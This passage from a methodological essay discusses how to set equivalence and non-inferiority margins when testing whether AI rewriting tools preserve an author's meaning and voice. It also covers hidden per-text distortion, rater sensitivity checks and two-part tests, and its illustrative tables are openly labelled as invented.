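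These re-evaluations had weaknesses too. According to Graham and colleagues, both used few judges, who often disagreed, and neither accounted for how likely its tests were to detect a real difference. The advantage for human translators in the table rests on only 92 sentences. The critics showed that the evidence for parity was inadequate, but they were less successful at measuring how far the system fell short. Their results also concern a system from 2018, so they don't show how well current models translate.

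## Setting the margin and looking beyond the average

An equivalence test can show that a rewrite differs from its source text by less than some margin, but it can't show whether the margin is sensible. The result means little if the margin is very wide, and hardly any study can pass if it is very narrow. Drug regulators have standard margins for some treatments. Campbell and Gustafson noted in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2020) that fields outside health research lacked guidelines for choosing a margin, and rewriting still doesn't seem to have a standard one.

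### Where a margin could come from

One candidate for the margin is how much an author's own drafts vary without any help. If the employee wrote the rota message on two different mornings, the versions would probably differ a little in how certain and how annoyed they sounded. A rewrite that differed no more than that would be hard to object to. But both drafts must try to express the same thing. The student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used are less suitable because the students revised them in response to an expert's comments.

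The margin could also be based on how much raters disagree with themselves. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people rate translations, measures this as the average gap between two scores that one person gave the same translation. Raters can agree very little with themselves on subjective questions. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had an Italian and a German expert rate descriptions of video for blind audiences, some of them twice. The experts' repeated ratings of overall quality agreed well, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.80, but kappa was only 0.04 for whether a description had a "contextual gap".

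This inconsistency is a poor basis for the margin, even though it can seem pointless to demand more precision than raters have. Most of it is random and averages out over many texts, whereas a tool that makes every author sound slightly more certain shifts the average no matter how many texts are rated. A margin based on inconsistency would also get wider as the raters became less consistent.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ALTRA-TEST* with a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. Their margin grows as the human annotators disagree more. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when the humans' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.1, but it began to pass below that. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. For human judgments of voice, alpha was 0.103 in the study by Li and colleagues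 and 0.11 in the study by Thillainathan and colleagues.

The smallest change that readers notice is more closely related to actual harm. An evaluator could write increasingly certain versions of a message and find the point at which readers can tell them apart. However, the manager who receives only the rewrite has nothing to compare it with, and may still react differently than they would have to the original. A better margin would be the smallest change that alters what readers conclude or do, such as whether the manager reconsiders the rota. Some researchers take a shortcut and derive the margin from the rating scale. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly half a rating category. This is easy to explain, but it depends on how many categories the scale has.

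Writers can also help set the margin by reporting which changes they would reject. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers how acceptable they would find various changes, the average score was 80.8 for seeming clearer but 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. Stance therefore needs a strict margin. The scores don't show how strict, because writers rated kinds of change, not amounts. A writer might accept a shift of 2 points but object to one of 10. Researchers could look for the limit by showing writers several versions of their own paragraph, with readers' ratings of each, and asking which they would refuse to send.

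Many studies avoid the question by using a conventional margin, such as 0.2 standard deviations. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares AI-written exam questions with real ones, justifies this margin partly by saying that 0.1 would require impractically large samples. That is a weak reason. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) tells drug companies to admit when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, rather than pick a margin they can achieve. The agency wants companies to justify margins from what they know about the disease and about patients' experiences.

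For rewriting, the closest equivalent is probably the smallest change that authors would reject or that would alter what readers do. Comparing the margin with how much authors' own drafts differ is a useful check, because their second drafts would fail if the margin were far smaller than that difference.

### How the choice changes the verdict

Suppose readers rate how certain each text's author seems, from 0 to 100. The rewrites score 3.0 points higher than the source texts on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 to 3.8. The margins in this table are invented but plausible.

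| Basis for the margin | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest shift that most authors would reject | 2 | Not equivalent, because the whole interval is outside |
| Smallest shift that changes what readers do | 3 | Undecided |
| Usual difference between an author's own drafts | 4 | Equivalent |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 4.4 | Equivalent |
| Usual gap between one rater's two scores for a text | 9 | Equivalent |

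The same data can therefore support all three possible verdicts.

Published results can be just as sensitive to the choice of margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of software that adjusts sound on request, compares a small model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The result passed with the chosen margin of 0.25 but would have failed with 0.20. The paper defends 0.25 as stricter than a common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have allowed a margin of 0.44. But that rule is so generous that the rise in apparent confidence that Röttger and colleagues found, about 0.35 standard deviations, would count as no change.

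*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tests whether safeguards such as a right of appeal matter more to applicants when the AI makes more errors. For four of five safeguards, the effect of the error rate was equivalent to zero with a margin of 0.05. With a margin of 0.03, two of those four fail the equivalence test, one of them by 0.0004.

Reporting the verdict for several margins helps if some are narrower than the main one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points out of 100 and also reports results for 5 and 7. Any comparison that passes at 3 also passes at 5 and 7, so the wider margins add nothing to it. Results for 1 and 2 would be more informative.

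### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can make any study pass. Campbell and Gustafson give the example of a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5. A researcher who then sets the margin at 0.51 can claim equivalence. The usual 5% limit on false claims holds only if the margin doesn't depend on the data.

Less blatant versions are common enough to watch for. *Outer Limits* (2026), a study of manipulated Reddit posts, found no significant differences and then ran equivalence tests with a margin of d = 0.50, a medium-sized effect. Every comparison passed. The researchers hadn't set the margin in advance, and they call these tests exploratory.

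*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles a missing margin better. For each result, it reports the smallest margin that would have passed and treats it only as a limit on how large the effect could be. One of these limits was 0.427, which the paper calls inconclusive because no one could defend so wide a margin. It also warns that changes too small to detect in one round might build up over repeated revisions, which matters for authors who have every new draft polished.

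A margin set beforehand can still be a poor one. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a drug for preventing strokes, with a pre-set margin of 2 percentage points. Both trials passed, but advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the margin too generous, and the FDA refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. By contrast, the FDA accepted a claim of non-inferiority for an inhaled insulin even though the company had set no margin, because the result met the FDA's standard margin for insulins.

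The margin should be set without reference to the results. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party choose it, since researchers benefit from a publishable finding. A company that sells a rewriting tool has an even stronger interest in a wide margin, so authors or publishers would be better placed to set it.

### What an average hides

Even with a good margin, a test of the average can miss distortion in individual texts. Suppose a tool rewrites 100 opinion pieces, making 50 authors seem 10 points more in favour of a proposal and 50 seem 10 points more against it. The average change is zero, with a 90% interval of about −1.7 to 1.7. The tool would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3, although it shifted every author's apparent stance by 10 points. Adding more texts would narrow the interval around zero but would not reveal these shifts.

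Changes to hedges can cancel out in the same way. Suppose a model makes 30% of claims more certain and 15% less certain by similar amounts, roughly the imbalance that Belem and colleagues found. The average reflects only the net shift toward certainty, even though 45% of the claims have changed.

Changes in the same direction can also differ greatly in size. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers' apparent confidence rose by 7.8 points on average, but by 18.3 for those who had seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) and by 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident (at the 90th).

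An average may also hide a problem that affects one group. Omar and colleagues tested whether language models could replace people in judging the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the human judges. Only one passed when the models had to pass separately in each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed for Latinx judges. They failed narrowly, and a model that faces 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one, so this is weak evidence of a serious mismatch. But the result is a good reason to check rewriting tools separately on, for example, texts by second-language writers.

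### Measuring each text

The simplest remedy is to average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction. In the example with 100 opinion pieces, the mean absolute change is 10 points, which reflects what the tool did much better.

This measure needs a baseline, because noisy ratings produce absolute changes even when the text stays the same. If the difference between two ratings of the same text has a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean absolute change is about 4 points without any rewriting. The evaluator should therefore have raters score some source texts twice and compare the mean absolute change between those ratings with the change after rewriting. The repeat ratings measure how much noise to allow for, but they don't set a limit on acceptable distortion.

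An evaluator can also report the share of rewrites that stay inside the margin. If 90 of 100 do, the true share could still be as low as about 84%, at 95% confidence. Each text needs several ratings, because a single careless rating can push a faithful rewrite outside the margin or a distorted rewrite inside it.

Serious errors, such as a reversed conclusion, need a separate count because they are too rare to affect an average much, but a single one can embarrass an author. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 100 randomly chosen rewrites contain no serious errors is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so finding no errors in 100 rewrites is still consistent with a rate of about 3%, or about 30 serious errors a year for someone who has 1,000 emails rewritten. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rewrites checked, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes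 about 3,000 rewrites without a serious error.

These limits assume that the checker catches every error. If it catches only 60%, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5% when it finds no errors in a sample of 100. If it catches only 22%, as one AI judge did with the planted changes in Kaliutau's reworded passages, the limit rises to about 13%.

### Raters who can't see the difference

Missed errors are especially dangerous in an equivalence study because they make the two texts look alike. Noisy ratings widen the interval, but raters who overlook a change give both texts the same score, so the interval is narrow and close to zero.

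Suppose every rewrite contains a distortion, and any rater who spots it takes one point off a five-point score. If only 20 of 200 raters spot it, the average drop is 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from about 0.07 to 0.13. With a margin of 0.2, the study would show equivalence even though every rewrite is distorted.

Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency says that lacking this sensitivity makes a trial more likely to produce false claims of equivalence, but not false claims that one drug is better. The most direct safeguard is a trial with three groups, in which patients receive the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial probably couldn't have detected a difference between the two drugs either, so their similar results are weak evidence that they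 are equivalent.

A rewriting study can do the same with a faithful version, the tool's version and a deliberately distorted version. The evaluator should decide beforehand how many of the distortions raters must catch, or how much lower they must score the distorted versions. If the raters don't meet that threshold, the study can't support a claim that the tool preserved the meaning, even if its interval is narrow.

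The planted changes have to resemble the ones that matter. Hassan and colleagues used damaged translations to screen out careless raters, but someone who notices an obviously broken sentence might still overlook a change from "may" to "will". The changes should also appear in fluent, reworded text, because Kaliutau's AI judges missed far more of them there than in passages that were otherwise unchanged. They should cover every layer the study makes claims about, since raters who are good at spotting missing facts may not notice that a reproach has been lost.

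The choice of source texts affects sensitivity too. For equivalence trials, the European Medicines Agency allows companies to choose patients in whom a difference would be easier to detect. A rewriting study can likewise use texts with plenty of hedges, exceptions and personal phrasing, since researchers can't tell whether a tool removes "may" if the texts never contain it.

Excluding certain cases can also make texts look more alike. In their main analysis, Röttger and colleagues excluded the 15.7% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own paragraph to the AI's. That was reasonable because they were studying text that people might actually send, and including those cases didn't change their conclusions. But in a study meant to show equivalence, excluding the rewrites that writers disliked could remove the most distorted ones.

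### A test in two parts

Equivalence alone is still the wrong goal, because an unchanged copy would pass. A rewriting tool should pass two tests, one for improving the text and one for not making preservation worse by more than the margin. Krishnamachari gives a similar example from computing: a new scheduling program matches an old one's speed within a margin of 2%, with an interval from −1.1% to 1.4%, and needs 36% to 44% less computing power.

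A test of rewriting tools could apply this to 200 work messages. Before seeing any rewrites, each message's author writes questions about what they meant, with the correct answers. Some readers rate the clarity of the source texts and rewrites from 0 to 100, and others answer the authors' questions. Preservation is the percentage of answers that match the author's, with a margin of 3 percentage points. The table shows invented results for three tools, with 90% intervals in brackets.

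| Tool | Change in clarity | Change in correct answers | Clearer? | Not worse by 3 points or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light editor | +0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.7) | Not shown | Yes |
| Careful rewriter | +8.0 (5.7 to 10.3) | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.9) | Yes | Yes |
| Free rewriter | +12.0 (9.7 to 14.3) | −2.0 (−3.7 to −0.3) | Yes | Not shown |

Only the careful rewriter passes. The light editor keeps the meaning, but there is no good evidence that it improves anything. The free rewriter produces the clearest text, but it may lower readers' understanding of what the authors meant by more than 3 points. Averaging the two changes would put the free rewriter first, at 5.0 against 3.6 for the careful one.

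The European Medicines Agency rules out a similar trade. Companies often expect a new drug to have other advantages, such as fewer side effects, but they may not use these to justify a wider margin on how well it works. The agency advises them to test the other advantage separately. Once the results are in, it can still accept a modest loss. An author could likewise choose the free rewriter for a routine announcement, knowing what might be lost.

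Requiring a tool to pass both tests doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad one. A tool that fails to improve clarity has at most a 5% chance of passing the clarity test, so its chance of passing both is also at most 5%. The same applies to a tool that loses too much meaning. But good tools also fail more often. If a good tool has an 80% chance of passing each test and the two results are unrelated, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. The evaluator should therefore plan for a larger sample than either test would need alone.

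Both parts of this test still use averages. The careful rewriter could have ruined a few messages completely, so a sensible evaluator would also set a limit on serious errors and check the tool against it.

### When a change for the better should fail

The two-part test uses a non-inferiority rule for preservation because an equivalence rule would also limit how much the rewrite could improve readers' understanding. Omar and colleagues found in simulations of human annotators and language models that the choice of rule can make a very large difference.

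Their test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how much the agreement changes. The model passes if agreement doesn't fall by more than a tenth of the humans' disagreement. For example, if alpha is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04. The researchers had created the data, so they knew the correct label for every item and could make a model more accurate than the humans. With 200 items, these more accurate models passed 98.4% of tests. Under an equivalence rule, which also requires that agreement not rise by more than the margin, the pass rate fell to 3.0%.

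The better models failed because they made fewer mistakes than the people they replaced, which raised agreement too much to count as equivalent. An equivalence test should work this way, so failing one doesn't show that a model is worse. Equivalence is also harder to demonstrate. With a slightly wider margin, models exactly as accurate as the humans passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

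For rewriting, the right rule depends on whether an author could object to changes in both directions or only one. Nobody minds if readers understand the intended message better, so non-inferiority is enough for comprehension. Commitment needs limits on both sides, because a rewrite can distort it by sounding too certain or too timid. A tool that turned every "may" into "will" would pass a test that checked only whether rewrites had become less certain. Stance and warmth need limits on both sides for the same reason.

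Some features of voice also need limits in both directions. A non-inferiority test for lost contractions would have passed the two models that overcorrected in van Nuenen's study, no matter how many contractions they added, even if a formal writer ended up sounding chatty.
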